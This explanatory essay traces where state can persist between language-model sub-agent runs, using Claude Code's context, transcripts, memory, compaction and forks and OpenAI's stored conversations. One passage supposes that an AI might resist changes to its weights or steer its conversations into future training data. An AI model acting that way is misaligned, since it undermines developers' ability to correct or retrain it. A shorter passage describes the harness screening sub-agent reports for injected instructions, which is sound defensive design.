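# Where persistent state can reside in multi-agent language-model systems

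## How a sub-agent is started, run and ended

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and ordinary software carries them out. Many of these agents can start others. The starting agent, called the parent, writes a task for the new agent, called the sub-agent. The sub-agent works on the task with its own instructions and input, sends back a report and stops. Programmers often use sub-agents to keep long searches out of the main agent's input, and sometimes to get a second opinion on finished work.

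People who work with sub-agents sometimes say that one remembers an earlier task or still has a goal from last week. For that to be literally true, something from the earlier task must have persisted somewhere and then reached the later one. It could have persisted in only a limited number of places, and identifying them takes a little knowledge of how models and the software around them work.

### What a model computes

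A language model works on tokens, whole numbers that stand for short pieces of text. A common word may be one token, a rare word several. The model itself is a fixed formula with a very large number of learned numerical parameters, its weights. Given a sequence of tokens, one pass through the formula yields a probability for every token that could come next:

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t;\ \theta)$$

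Here $x_1, \dots, x_t$ are the tokens so far and $\theta$ are the weights. Software uses these probabilities to pick one token, either the most likely one or a random draw, then adds it to the sequence and runs the formula again. A reply of a hundred tokens takes about a hundred passes, and the only inputs to each pass are the weights and the tokens.

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes training as an offline process. The developer adjusts the weights on very large collections of text, then freezes them, and the model does not go on learning while people use it. So if a person uses the same model on Monday and on Thursday, $\theta$ is the same on both days and any difference in the probabilities comes from the tokens. (Developers can of course train again and release a new version, but that is a separate event from anybody's conversation.)

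The context window is the sequence of tokens that the model gets as input. The term also refers to the limit on its length, which counts input and output tokens together. Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, an interactive simulation of a coding session, assumes a window of 200,000 tokens. In it, the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, takes up 4,200 tokens, a one-sentence request to fix a bug takes up 45, and reading one source file takes up 2,400. At that rate, about eighty file reads would fill the window, which is not many for an agent exploring a large project.

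### The agent loop

A model only outputs tokens. Ordinary software called the harness assembles the model's input, turns some of its output tokens into actions by executing tool calls, and saves its records. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents work in much the same way.

The harness puts the instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into a context and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, for example to list the files in a directory. For a tool request, the harness runs the command, appends the request and its result to the context, and sends the longer context back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final message. One user instruction can lead to hundreds of rounds. When the context gets close to the limit, the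 harness replaces it with a shorter summary so that the work can continue, a step called compaction.

Each new context normally begins with an exact copy of the previous one. As of January 2026, Codex resent the entire history with every call because OpenAI wanted requests to be stateless, so that the server does not have to keep the conversation between calls. If every round adds the same amount of text, then $n$ rounds send $1 + 2 + \dots + n = n(n+1)/2$ times that amount, and Bolin acknowledges that the traffic grows with the square of the conversation's length. Even within a single run, then, an agent appears to keep its train of thought because the harness supplies the whole record again at every step.

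The loop also has effects outside the context. Bolin notes that a coding agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine, and that the closing message does little more than signal that the work is over. That code stays on the disk after the loop ends.

### A reviewer on Monday

A programmer using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can set up a sub-agent to review code. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* includes an example definition file. The file names the sub-agent "code-reviewer" and gives it three tools, for reading files, finding files by name and searching for text inside them. Two sentences of instructions follow, telling the sub-agent to give specific feedback on quality, security and best practices.

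On Monday the programmer writes a page that displays search results and asks the main agent to review it. The main agent, now a parent, calls a tool with input that includes a task message, such as "review the changes to the search page and report any bugs". Anthropic lets the parent pass only this message to an ordinary sub-agent. The harness opens a new context containing the reviewer's instructions, the task message and some standing material about the project, but not the parent's conversation with the programmer. Leaving out that conversation is much of the reason to use a sub-agent for a review. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends one when the user wants a judgement free of the main conversation's assumptions and blind spots.

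The reviewer now runs its own agent loop. It reads the new code, searches for the places that call it, and finds that the code rounds the number of pages down, so the last few results never appear. It reports this bug in a final message. The harness passes that message to the parent but keeps the reviewer's file reads and searches out of the parent's context. By default the reviewer works in the background, so the parent can do other work and get the report in a later turn.

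A run lasts from when the harness starts a sub-agent until the sub-agent stops. It can end without a finished report if a user stops it, a server error interrupts it, or the sub-agent reaches a preset limit on its number of turns. In the last case, the sub-agent returns whatever it has, and the harness marks the result as partial. According to Anthropic, sub-agents may also start their own sub-agents, by default up to three layers below the main conversation and with at most twenty running at once. A sub-agent that starts others is also a parent. The reviewer in this example has only its three reading and searching tools, so it cannot start sub-agents or edit files.

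### What is left by Thursday

After the final message, the harness makes no further model calls for that run. No process keeps running for the sub-agent, and the same weights go on serving other people's requests. The harness also removes what it set up only for that run. According to Anthropic, this includes connections to tool servers that belong to that sub-agent alone and small scripts that run in response to events during its work. If the sub-agent worked in a temporary copy of the project and changed nothing in it, the harness removes that copy too.

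Monday's report remains in the parent's context after the sub-agent ends. The run's transcript, a record of its messages, tool calls and results, is saved in a separate file, which Claude Code deletes after 30 days unless the user sets a different period. If the sub-agent had been allowed to edit files, its edits would also have remained.

The line "memory: user" in the definition file would have added to this list. Anthropic explains that it gives the sub-agent a directory for notes that survives across conversations, and that the harness switches on the tools for writing to it. The documentation's example is a code reviewer told to record the recurring issues it finds. A sub-agent called "code-reviewer" may therefore keep notes between conversations or not, and the name on the screen doesn't show which.

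On Thursday the programmer asks for another review. The new report includes a warning about page counts that round down, and the programmer tells a colleague that the reviewer "remembered" Monday's bug.

A reviewer sub-agent can report the same bug on Monday and Thursday without remembering it. Calling a sub-agent again creates a new instance by default, so Thursday's reviewer would start with none of Monday's work in its context. But the parent had Monday's report and may have copied the finding into Thursday's task message. The parent could also have resumed the old reviewer, which restores its full history of tool calls, results and reasoning, or started a fork, a sub-agent that inherits the parent's entire conversation. Or the bug may still be in the code, and the same model with the same instructions could have found it twice. Thursday's report might read the same in all of these cases.

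Something from Monday's run could have lasted in any of the places below.

| Place | Who writes it | Usual lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| The sub-agent's context window | The harness, from the task message, the model's output and tool results | Until the run stops; compaction may shorten it sooner |
| The parent's context window | The harness, which adds the sub-agent's report | Until the parent's conversation ends or compaction drops the report |
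| Saved transcript | The harness | Often weeks; 30 days by default in Claude Code |
| Key-value cache (intermediate results for tokens already processed, which spare the servers from computing them again) | The servers that run the model | Short; the operator sets it |
| Memory store (files or a database for notes that later runs can get back) | The sub-agent through tools, or the harness | Until someone deletes or rewrites the notes |
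| Scratchpad in the context (working notes) | The model | Same as the context window |
| Scratchpad in a file | The sub-agent through a tool | Until someone deletes the file |
| Shared files, such as the project's code | Agents and people | Until someone changes or deletes them |
| Other artifacts of tool calls, such as cache entries, directory names and running processes | The tools | Anything from seconds to years |
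| Weights | The developer, through training | Until the developer replaces the model |

### Two popular errors

People commonly believe either that a model learns from every chat or that nothing can carry over because models are stateless.

*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 Chinese users about the memory feature of OpenAI's ChatGPT. Some participants thought that whatever the system retained was deleted when the dialogue window closed. Others thought the company relabelled old chats and used them to train the model. Neither account fits the feature, which extracts notes from a user's dialogues and inserts them into the context of later ones.

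Wrong expectations of memory also turn up in chat logs, though rarely. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, screened 11,429 conversations about Python programming from a free chat service that ran in 2023 and 2024. They found 450 in which the user seemed to assume the service had an ability it lacked. In 8 of those, the user referred to an earlier conversation as if the assistant could still see it, but the service had no accounts and treated each conversation as a fresh session. The count is weak evidence of how many people hold this belief, because users can hold it without ever mentioning an old conversation. Some of the interviewees made the opposite mistake, ruling out memory in a service that was designed to have it.

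A chat does not change the model's weights, so the belief about learning is mistaken. Lin allows that a company may keep its logs and train on them later, but this is a deliberate act by the developer and produces a later version of the model. "Stateless", in Lin's account, means only that the weights stay fixed during ordinary use. The belief about statelessness takes this correct statement about the model and wrongly applies it to the whole system. Codex, for example, continues its conversations even though every request it sends is stateless.

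A formula from Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey of the field, shows where the gaps are. They write an agent's action at step $t$ as

$$a_t = \pi(o_t, m_t, Q)$$

where $Q$ is the task, $o_t$ is what the agent observes of its surroundings and of the history visible to it, and $m_t$ is whatever the system has fetched from a memory store. The policy $\pi$ is the model with its weights. On Thursday $\pi$ can be the very function it was on Monday. If Monday's reviewer had been able to write notes, they could come back through $m_t$, and a comment that the programmer typed into the code after reading Monday's report would come back through $o_t$ as soon as the new reviewer opened the file.

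## What it means for a sub-agent to carry state forward

If we say that the reviewer "remembered" Monday's bug, we are claiming that Monday's run contributed something to Thursday's report. The two reports could match even if it contributed nothing, so checking the claim requires a definition that distinguishes these cases.

### Three conditions

An earlier run carries state forward to a later run when it writes something, such as a note, a file edit or a report to the parent, that lasts until the later run and affects what that run does. The written content can affect the later run either as tokens in the context or by changing how a tool behaves. A carrier is the place where the content lasts. The write path is the series of steps by which the earlier run changes the carrier, and the read path is the series of steps by which the carrier's content reaches the later run.

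People tend to forget the last condition. Suppose the programmer had given the reviewer a memory directory. According to Anthropic, the harness starts each run by copying the beginning of a file called MEMORY.md into the reviewer's instructions, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first. On Monday the reviewer adds its note about page counts at line 350. On Thursday the harness loads the first 200 lines, the new reviewer never opens the rest of the file, and the review goes exactly as it would have without the note. The note is still in the file, but Monday's run has carried no state forward to Thursday's.

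The same thing happens in larger stores that an agent has to search. When a search misses the right records, the system behaves as though it had never remembered them, according to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the software around models.

### The counterfactual form

The three conditions amount to a counterfactual: had the earlier run gone differently, with all else fixed, the later run would have behaved differently. Software usually picks a model's tokens partly at random, so the comparison has to be between probabilities. Let $A$ be the earlier run and $Y$ some named aspect of the later run's behaviour, such as whether its report mentions page counts. The earlier run carried state forward, in that respect, if it could have gone in two ways, $a$ and $a'$, for which

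$$P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(A = a)) \neq P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(A = a'))$$

The "do" means that someone sets the outcome of the earlier run instead of observing it. Suppose, for example, that half of all projects contain the rounding bug, and that a reviewer reports it 80% of the time when it is present and never when it is absent. Reviewers keep no notes. If Monday's reviewer reported the bug, Thursday's reviewer reports it with probability 0.8. If Monday's reviewer did not report it, the bug is probably absent, and Thursday's probability is about 0.13. The two reports are strongly correlated even though nothing passed between the runs. But forcing Monday's run to report the bug or to stay silent doesn't change the code, so Thursday's probability across all projects is 0.4 either way.

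"All else fixed" covers whatever did not depend on the earlier run: the weights, the reviewer's instructions, the programmer's request and the code as it stood on Monday morning. So if the parent would have written a different task message after a different report, the comparison must let the message differ, because holding it fixed would hide the transfer the comparison is meant to detect.

Whether the counterfactual holds also depends on which behaviour $Y$ stands for. Thursday's reviewer may read Monday's note but be certain to find the bug even without it. The counterfactual then fails for the warning, which would appear either way. It still holds for the order of reading if the reviewer opened the faulty file first because of the note. Backup causes like this are a familiar problem for counterfactual definitions of causation, and naming the behaviour reduces the problem but doesn't remove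 it.

### Published definitions of memory

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in Large Language Models*, define a model's memory as a persistent state that is written during training or use, is later read, and systematically affects the model's outputs. They describe such a state by its storage location, persistence, write path and access method. These four properties correspond closely to a carrier, its duration and its two paths. Their test for doubtful cases is that search components and caches count as memory only if what they return enters the generation of text and reproducibly affects the output. By that test, too, the note at line 350 does not function as memory on Thursday.

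The two definitions differ on who must have written the state. Zhang and colleagues count training as a form of writing, so they would class a model's knowledge that Paris is the capital of France as memory. It is not carried state in the sense used here, because no earlier sub-agent run put it there. Conversely, a temporary file that misleads one later run on one occasion is carried state, but its effect is hardly systematic or reproducible. Their definition is meant for classifying the parts of a system, while the one used here is meant for checking a claim about two particular runs.

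*Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later survey, classifies memory by how the model represents it, when it changes and how long it persists. It leaves out the fixed weights from pretraining and any memory managed by software outside the model. A reviewer's notes directory and the pretrained weights therefore count as memory in the earlier survey but are out of scope in this one, so whether a system "has memory" depends on the definition used. The later survey measures persistence by how long stored information can keep influencing computation, which may be shorter than the time it physically exists. This measure closely fits the third condition.

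### Four things that people mistake for carried state

Two runs have a common cause when they share something from the start, such as weights or instructions, that makes them alike without any transfer between them. Two runs of the same model, given the same task, will often arrive at the same plan. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) measured how similar a model's answers are when it receives the same open-ended request repeatedly. The researchers turned each answer into a vector and computed the similarity of pairs, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. Even with settings that allow high randomness, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

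*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) provides a baseline for that number. Two answers with different ideas, such as one that describes time as a river and another that describes it as a thief, have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 because they answer the same request. So a good part of the similarity comes from the request, and less comes from the model than the first figure suggests. This split hardly matters for claims about sub-agents, because a shared request and shared weights can both make runs similar without anything passing from one run to the next.

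Configuration written by a person can also look like memory. Anthropic distinguishes CLAUDE.md files, in which people write standing instructions for a project, from "auto memory", notes that Claude writes for itself. A CLAUDE.md file persists for months and reaches most sub-agents, which would explain why Monday's and Thursday's reviewers both ask for two-space indentation. But neither reviewer wrote the rule, so it does not meet the first condition.

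Whether a CLAUDE.md file carries state depends on the history of each line, not on the file's name. The /init command has Claude write a first CLAUDE.md from its own reading of the code, and in one optional mode a sub-agent explores the code before Claude proposes the text. That sub-agent's findings can end up in instructions that later sub-agents load. Anthropic also advises people to add a line when Claude makes the same mistake a second time. Although a person writes that line, it carries state by the counterfactual test because an earlier run helped cause it.

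Derived state is stored data that a computer can recompute exactly from other stored data, so it adds no information to them. For example, deleting a search index built from a folder of notes makes the next search slower, but rebuilding the index gives the same results as before. Anything that persists in the index also persists in the notes, so counting both would count one carrier twice. If somebody deletes the notes but keeps the index, the index can no longer be recomputed and becomes a carrier itself. The key-value cache is also derived state, apart from tiny rounding differences, since the same model can rebuild it from the transcript. The summary that a model writes in compaction is not derived state, because a second attempt could well produce a different summary.

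A collective record can remain in use after every agent that wrote in it has ended. For example, twenty reviewers might each add a line to a file of known bugs, with ten of them reporting the same rounding error. After all twenty runs have ended, a new reviewer reads the file and checks for rounding errors. It would still do so if any one of those ten lines were missing, so no single earlier run passes the counterfactual test for this behaviour, although the ten together do. The record persists and has effects, but this does not mean that any reviewer persists or that the new one is continuing a particular predecessor's work.

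### Which thing persisted

"It persisted" may refer to at least five different things, and what would have to last is different for each.

| What "it" refers to | What would have to last |
|---|---|
| The single run | The run's own activity, without ending |
| The resumed transcript | The saved transcript, which the harness must put back into a context |
| The named role | The name and its definition, plus the role's notes if the claim is about memory |
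| The model | The weights |
| The group | A shared record or practice that new members take up |

*The Artificial Self* lists six ways to draw an AI's boundaries, including a succession of related models and all the copies running at one moment. It points out that self-preservation would mean something different for each. An AI that thought of itself as its weights might resist changes to them, while one that thought of itself as a character might try to get its conversations into the next model's training data.

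A run cannot persist into a later one, because it has to end before the later one counts as a separate run. According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), the philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that even a single conversation has a lasting subject, because he thinks only the transcript and the unchanged weights connect one step of the model's computation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model's internal results for earlier tokens connect the steps far more richly than the text does. Their disagreement is about where a mind might be, if there is one, and doesn't affect whether Monday's note changed Thursday's review.

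To resume a sub-agent, the harness has to restore its saved transcript. Anthropic describes resuming as a new run under the same ID, so the original run does not continue. Restoration can also go wrong. Before a fix in Claude Code, a sub-agent that received a message just after it finished could lose its most recent work.

Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that the individual people talk to is a virtual entity tied to a conversation's thread of memory, not the model or the hardware. Beckmann and Butlin object that a thread can pass from one model to another. In their example, Claude wrote a line of verse that began "His hunger" and ended in "rabbit", and the planned rhyme could be detected inside the model before the line began. If another model took over after the first two words, it would receive those words but not the plan, and might end the line with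 "habit". A similar switch could happen to resumed sub-agents. Anthropic notes that earlier versions of Claude Code dropped a model choice made for a single invocation when the sub-agent was resumed, so a different model could continue the same transcript.

A named role needs very little to persist. In Claude Code, a sub-agent's identity comes only from the name field in its definition file. If a programmer rewrites the instructions for "code-reviewer", later sub-agents with that name will follow the new instructions. A newer agent can also take over a name during a session, and the harness then refuses to deliver a message meant for the older one.

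Conversely, an agent can lose its role while its conversation continues. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) tested this by giving agents a persona and later asking who was speaking. The persona was highly stable while system-level instructions supported it. Once the experimenters removed that support, a rich conversation could sustain the persona for a time, but after a short automated exchange some agents went back to describing themselves as Claude, an AI assistant. These results show that a continuing conversation is poor evidence that the role has continued, though the experiments covered one model family and one software setup, and how often agents lose the persona may differ elsewhere.

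The model's weights persist, but they would be the same whatever the reviewer sub-agent did on Monday, so they carry no state forward from that run. A group can persist while all its members change, as a newspaper does, provided that new members read the shared record and add to it.

### Facts, goals, skills, dispositions and experiences

Carried state can affect a later run without containing anything a person would call a memory. If a sub-agent fills the disk with temporary files on Monday and this makes Thursday's tests fail, the definition rightly counts the files as carried state, because they affected the later run. Saying that a later run has a fact or a goal from an earlier one is a stronger claim, because it means that the carrier supplied that particular content.

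A fact is the easiest kind of state for a sub-agent to carry forward. One stored sentence, such as "the search page rounds its page count down", is enough if the sub-agent reads and uses it in a later run.

A note such as "Next: convert the remaining tests" carries a goal forward only if a later run works on the tests because of it. Until then, the note only records a plan. Even when a note does have this effect, a sub-agent's goal usually comes from its task message. If a programmer asks for the same thing every morning, the goal recurs because of those requests.

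Skills can reside in the weights, which the two runs share from the start, or in a written procedure. Zhou and colleagues class the history of past attempts as memory, and they class reusable guidance that the harness derives from a repeated pattern in that history as a skill. The label doesn't change the result of the counterfactual. If Monday's failed attempts led to the guidance that Thursday's run follows, Monday's run carried something forward.

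Dispositions are tendencies, such as a reviewer's habit of complaining about minor style issues. Most of them come from the weights and the instructions, so finding the same habit in two runs is weak evidence of transfer. However, a note from an earlier run that reads "the programmer only wants serious bugs" could make every later reviewer more lenient, and that change in the habit would be carried over from the earlier run.

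Experience is the hardest of the five to make sense of. Zhou and colleagues use "episodic experience" for records of earlier decisions, tool calls and failures, which can pass from run to run. But a person who remembers a dinner has more than a record of it, and philosophers have tried to work out what more they have. *Beyond the Causal Theory?* (Michaelian and Robins, 2018) sets out the best-known answer, which Martin and Deutscher gave in 1966. On their account, someone remembers an event if they now represent it, they experienced it when it happened, and a memory trace inside them causally connects the experience to the representation.

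The trace is there to rule out relearning. In one of Michaelian and Robins's examples, a man called Roger sees a magic show, tells his friend Lane about it and then loses all memory of his past in an accident. Lane later tells him about the show. Roger's experience did cause his present belief, by way of Lane, but Roger has relearned the event and does not remember it. A new run that reads an old run's notes looks a good deal like Roger listening to Lane. To call it remembering, one would have to treat the notes as internal to a subject that was there on both days, perhaps the named role together with its directory, and to hold that this subject experienced something on Monday. Carried state establishes neither. (The theory is also in dispute for people. Michaelian and Robins describe how research on memory as a constructive process has led some philosophers to give up the requirement of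 a trace.)

### Three hard cases

Suppose a reviewer finds a bug on Monday, and on Thursday a new reviewer with a fresh context reads the same files and rediscovers it. Monday's run carried nothing forward, because Thursday's reviewer would have been just as likely to find the bug if Monday's had missed it. Monday's run does carry state forward if its result changed the project. For example, the parent may have read the report and added a comment beside the faulty line. A commit message describing the bug would also work, because Anthropic gives most new sub-agents a snapshot of the project's version-control status, which can include recent commits. Thursday's reviewer could then learn of Monday's finding before opening any files.

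If the parent puts a summary of Monday's report into Thursday's task message, that summary is carried state. The report is the write path, the parent's context is the carrier, and the task message is the read path. The later run receives only what the parent included, so it may get Monday's finding without the searches behind it. If the parent would have sent the same message whatever Monday's report said, the counterfactual fails, even if the message describes the bug correctly. When the counterfactual holds, the case is closer to Roger's relearning than to remembering, with the parent in Lane's role.

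In the last case, two sub-agents get the same task on different days, and each creates a directory for its work. One names it "pagination-fix" and the other "fix-pagination". The names are similar because the same model given the same task tends to choose similar words, not because the sub-agents had any contact. If the first had named its directory "scratch", the second would still have chosen "fix-pagination". If both had chosen exactly the same name, though, the second sub-agent would have found the first one's directory and files. The matching name would carry no state itself, but it would let the second sub-agent read those files, and whatever it took from them would be carried state.

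## The context window and the saved transcript

An earlier run's influence on a later one is easier to trace through the later run's context than through a tool, because the harness fills the context by rules that a programmer can look up. Claude Code is convenient to study because Anthropic's documentation, which covers releases up to version 2.1.319, lists each item in the context at start-up.

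Adding a detail to Monday's review will help tell the routes apart. Besides finding the rounding bug, the reviewer suspected that the sorting code dropped duplicate results. It read that code, found no such problem, and left the suspicion and the check out of its report.

### What a new sub-agent starts with

Before a new sub-agent takes its first step, its context can contain six things.

| Item | What it contains | How an earlier run could have affected it |
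|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The text of the definition file, plus details such as the working directory | An agent may have edited the definition file |
| Task message | Whatever the parent wrote when it delegated the task | The parent may have copied from an earlier report |
| Project instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md | Standing instructions at the personal, project and organisation level | An agent, or a person reacting to a run, may have added a line |
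| Repository status | The current branch, the state of the files and recent commits | An earlier run may have changed or committed files |
| Preloaded skills | The full text of up to 32 written procedures named in the definition file | An agent may have written or revised a procedure |
| List of siblings | The names of the main agent and of other named agents in the session | An earlier agent that had a name may be on the list |

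(If the definition file also gives the sub-agent a memory directory, the beginning of its notes comes in with the system prompt.)

Many sub-agents get fewer than six. A sub-agent gets the list of siblings only if it has the message-sending tool and at least one other agent has a name, so a reviewer with only reading and searching tools never gets it. A programmer can also switch off the instruction files for one sub-agent, though an organisation's policy files usually still load.

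A small change in the harness can create a new read path. Around version 2.1.210, Anthropic gave sub-agents a snapshot of the repository status from the start of the parent's session. The harness now reads the status when each sub-agent starts. If one sub-agent commits a bug fix and the parent then starts another in the same session, the second can see the commit message before it opens a file. Under the old rule, its snapshot would not have included the fix. The model and the definition file could be the same in both cases, so anyone tracing a claim about persistence needs to know which version of the harness was running.

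A sub-agent with the messaging tool can also use a name on the list of siblings as an address to message a sibling that has already finished. The message restarts the finished sub-agent with its old history, and in an interactive terminal session its answer goes to the sub-agent that asked. A new reviewer with the tool could therefore learn of the suspicion about sorting without the parent passing anything on.

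A new sub-agent doesn't get the parent's conversation, the files the parent has read, the skills the parent has already used, or the notes the main agent keeps for itself. The six items it does get don't include the transcript of an earlier run, even a run from the same definition file. So if the parent starts Thursday's reviewer in the ordinary way, the reviewer begins without the sorting suspicion, because in this example nobody wrote it into any of the six items.

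Two built-in sub-agents, Explore and Plan, start with even less context. Explore searches a project's code, and Plan gathers material for a plan. Both skip the instruction files and the repository status, so an earlier run can influence how they begin mainly through the task message. Anthropic used to describe them as one-shot agents that returned no ID and could not be resumed. It now says only that they can finish without giving the parent an ID to resume them with, and it advises using another kind of sub-agent for work that will continue later. In a current release, it is therefore worth checking whether the parent received an ID, because without one the parent cannot resume Explore to retrieve anything that Explore read but did not report.

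### The parent as a relay

According to Anthropic's walkthrough of a session, when the reviewer finishes, its report goes into the parent's context with a small block of metadata. The harness first scans the report, because a sub-agent may have read a file or web page containing instructions aimed at the parent. The harness may add a backslash to text that imitates its own messages, or a warning line at the top, but it never removes or rewords anything.

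The parent's context can carry state between sub-agents, and Anthropic recommends using it this way when a task has several stages. The parent runs the sub-agents in sequence and passes the relevant parts of each result to the next. In one of Anthropic's examples, a code reviewer looks for performance problems and an optimizer then fixes them. The optimizer's goal comes from the user's request, and its list of problems comes from the reviewer through the parent, though an observer who saw only the optimizer might think it had been pursuing these problems for some time.

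Findings can be lost each time one agent reports to another, as when the reviewer left its suspicion about the sorting out of its report. Nested sub-agents add another report. If the reviewer had given the sorting check to its own sub-agent, the result would have reached the main agent only if both reports included it.

The parent can also distort what it passes on. If it writes "the search page loses results" and doesn't mention page counts, the next reviewer may investigate the database query, where nothing is wrong. The distorted message would still count as carried state, since a different report on Monday would have led Thursday's reviewer to look somewhere else.

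The relay depends on what remains in the parent's context. If the programmer opens a new session on Thursday, the new main agent starts without Monday's conversation, though its automatic memory may contain a note about it. Even in the same session, Claude Code may have condensed the report by then, because it compacts conversations that are close to their limit and sometimes ones the user has left idle.

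### Forks

Sub-agents other than forks start without the parent's conversation. The harness starts a fork with the parent's system prompt, tools, model and message history as of that moment, plus the new task. The fork then works and reports back like any other sub-agent.

A fork inherits information about earlier sub-agents only through its parent, which in the reviewer's case has only the report. A fork made on Thursday would have Monday's report word for word if the parent still had it in full, or a line of summary if compaction had shortened it. Neither version would include the sorting suspicion.

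Suppose the parent starts two forks at the same moment to try two ways of fixing the bug. The forks will probably resemble each other in many ways because they share the same history up to that point, even though nothing transfers between them. If the parent instead waits for one fork's result before starting the other, the later fork inherits that result as part of the conversation, so the earlier fork may have passed state to it.

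Since version 2.1.302, Claude Code has by default let the main agent start forks without the programmer asking for them. Interactive terminal sessions have had this default since version 2.1.232. A programmer who assumes that every sub-agent starts fresh might therefore mistake knowledge that a fork inherited for the fork's own memory.

### Resuming from a transcript

The other exception is resuming, which brings back a particular sub-agent's history. It takes several steps:

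1. While the sub-agent works, the harness writes its transcript to a file whose name includes the sub-agent's ID.
2. When the sub-agent finishes, the parent receives that ID.
3. Later the parent sends a message to the ID, or to the sub-agent's name if it has one.
4. The harness starts a new run under the same ID and gives it the earlier history, including the reasoning, followed by the new message.

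If the parent resumes Monday's reviewer on Thursday, the new run's context includes both the suspicion about sorting and the code that disproved it. The reviewer can answer a question such as "did you look at duplicates?" without searching again. Resuming is the only ordinary way to start Thursday's review that preserves this context.

The history also contains the text of the search page as it was on Monday. If the programmer edited the page on Tuesday, the resumed reviewer has only the old text in its context until it reads the file again. A resumed run can therefore carry forward outdated information that a new run would avoid by having to read the current file.

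A parent can resume a sub-agent only if the sub-agent's transcript still exists, normally for 30 days, and the harness will load it. A transcript belongs to one session, so after a restart the programmer has to resume that session before the parent can resume the sub-agent. If the user stopped a sub-agent by hand, the harness at first rejects the parent's message and returns a notice that the user cancelled the agent. The user can still restart the sub-agent by typing into its transcript.

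Until somebody resumes the sub-agent, its transcript usually has no more effect on later runs than the unread note at line 350. (A transcript is an ordinary file, so an agent with access to its directory could also open it as it would any other. That would be a read path too, though one that leaves a visible tool call.)

### What compaction removes

A resumed run may not have the whole history to work with if the sub-agent compacted along the way. Each sub-agent compacts when its own context window fills up. The window's size depends on the sub-agent's model, so a parent with a million-token window can start a sub-agent with a much smaller one. In Anthropic's example log entry, automatic compaction began when a sub-agent had used 167,189 tokens.

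Compaction summarises only the message history, so the system prompt stays the same. According to Anthropic, the harness then reloads from disk the instruction file at the project's root and the skills the agent had used. It cuts each skill to 5,000 tokens and drops the oldest skills first to keep the total within 25,000. Instructions that apply only to certain files or subdirectories are lost until the agent next reads a file they apply to.

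The newer documentation adds that the harness rereads up to five files, the most recently modified of those the agent has read or edited. If a file is longer than 5,000 tokens, the harness restores only its path. It therefore restores at most 25,000 tokens of file content, about 15% of the context in the log example.

The rest of the history survives only as far as the summary records it. A reviewer that has read forty files loses most of their exact wording, along with the searches that found nothing and the ideas it rejected. The summary might include "checked the sorting code, no fault found", which keeps the result but not the reason for it. It might also omit the sorting code, in which case the reviewer could well suspect it again and repeat the check from scratch.

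In the main conversation, a user can influence what survives compaction by running the command with an instruction, such as to focus on one bug. The summary then keeps what the user chose. If the agent still prioritizes that bug a hundred steps later, the user's instruction may be the reason.

Compacting the main conversation does not change the sub-agents' transcripts, because the harness stores them in separate files. A few days after a reviewer sub-agent reports, the parent's context may contain only one line of the report, while the reviewer's transcript still contains all of it. Asking the parent what the reviewer found could therefore produce a quite different answer from resuming the reviewer and asking it directly. A sub-agent's transcript also records each compaction of that sub-agent's context, so readers can check those entries to learn what a resumed run had to work with.

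### Names and IDs

The harness gives the same name to every sub-agent it starts from one definition file, so two runs called "code-reviewer" may share nothing else except their instructions.

Claude Code has a feature called agent teams for coordinating several agents. When it is enabled, the parent can also name an individual sub-agent when starting it and later send messages to that name. A newer agent can take over the name, so the name does not establish continuity by itself.

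Suppose the parent starts a sub-agent called "reviewer", exchanges messages with it, and later starts another sub-agent with the same name. The parent then writes to "reviewer" to ask about the earlier work. Before sending the message, Anthropic's harness checks whether the name still refers to the agent it reached earlier in the conversation. The name now refers to the newer agent, so the harness blocks the message and reports which agent has the name. If the older agent is still running, the parent can reach it by its ID. The check covers only the current conversation and resets when the user clears that conversation.

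A sub-agent's history can still exist after its name stops working. When a user restarts Claude Code and resumes the session, the parent can no longer use the names it assigned before its last compaction. Before version 2.1.299, no names survived a restart. The parent can still reach the sub-agent by its ID, and after one message sent that way, the name works again unless a newer agent has taken it.

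An ID is better evidence of shared history than a name, because the harness stores the transcript under the ID and restores the history from there. But one ID can cover several runs with a compaction between them, so two runs with the same ID may share less than expected.

### Conversation state on OpenAI's servers

Claude Code keeps its sub-agent transcripts in files on the user's machine. OpenAI lets developers choose where to keep the equivalent record. A program can resend the whole history with every request, as Codex did in January 2026. It can instead send the ID of the previous response and let the server supply the earlier history. Or it can create a conversation object, which stores messages, tool calls and tool outputs under a lasting ID that the program can reuse from another session or device.

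OpenAI keeps response objects for 30 days by default, though a developer can turn this storage off. The 30-day limit does not apply to items in a conversation object, so a conversation can outlast any transcript that Claude Code keeps under its default setting. Either kind of history has to go back into the context before it can influence the model's output, and OpenAI bills all the earlier input tokens in a chain of responses as input again.

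Top-level instructions apply only to the request that includes them, so a program can also continue a conversation under different instructions. For example, it can continue a reviewer's chain of responses with instructions for a translator. The model's context would then include the reviewer's history but not the reviewer's instructions.

An unusual part of OpenAI's system is the reasoning item, which holds the tokens a reasoning model generates to work through a problem before it answers. OpenAI does not show developers the text of this reasoning, but a program that keeps its own history receives it in encrypted form and can send it back with the next request so that the model can use it.

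Sending a reasoning item back doesn't guarantee that the model gets it. By default, models released before GPT-5.6 ignore reasoning from earlier turns, even when it is in the request, whereas the GPT-5.6 models include it. The service also removes the items if the program switches to another model family, a less capable model or a different organisation. OpenAI describes this as one of its safeguards against distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. From GPT-6.2 on, editing part of the history makes the service drop the reasoning that follows that part.

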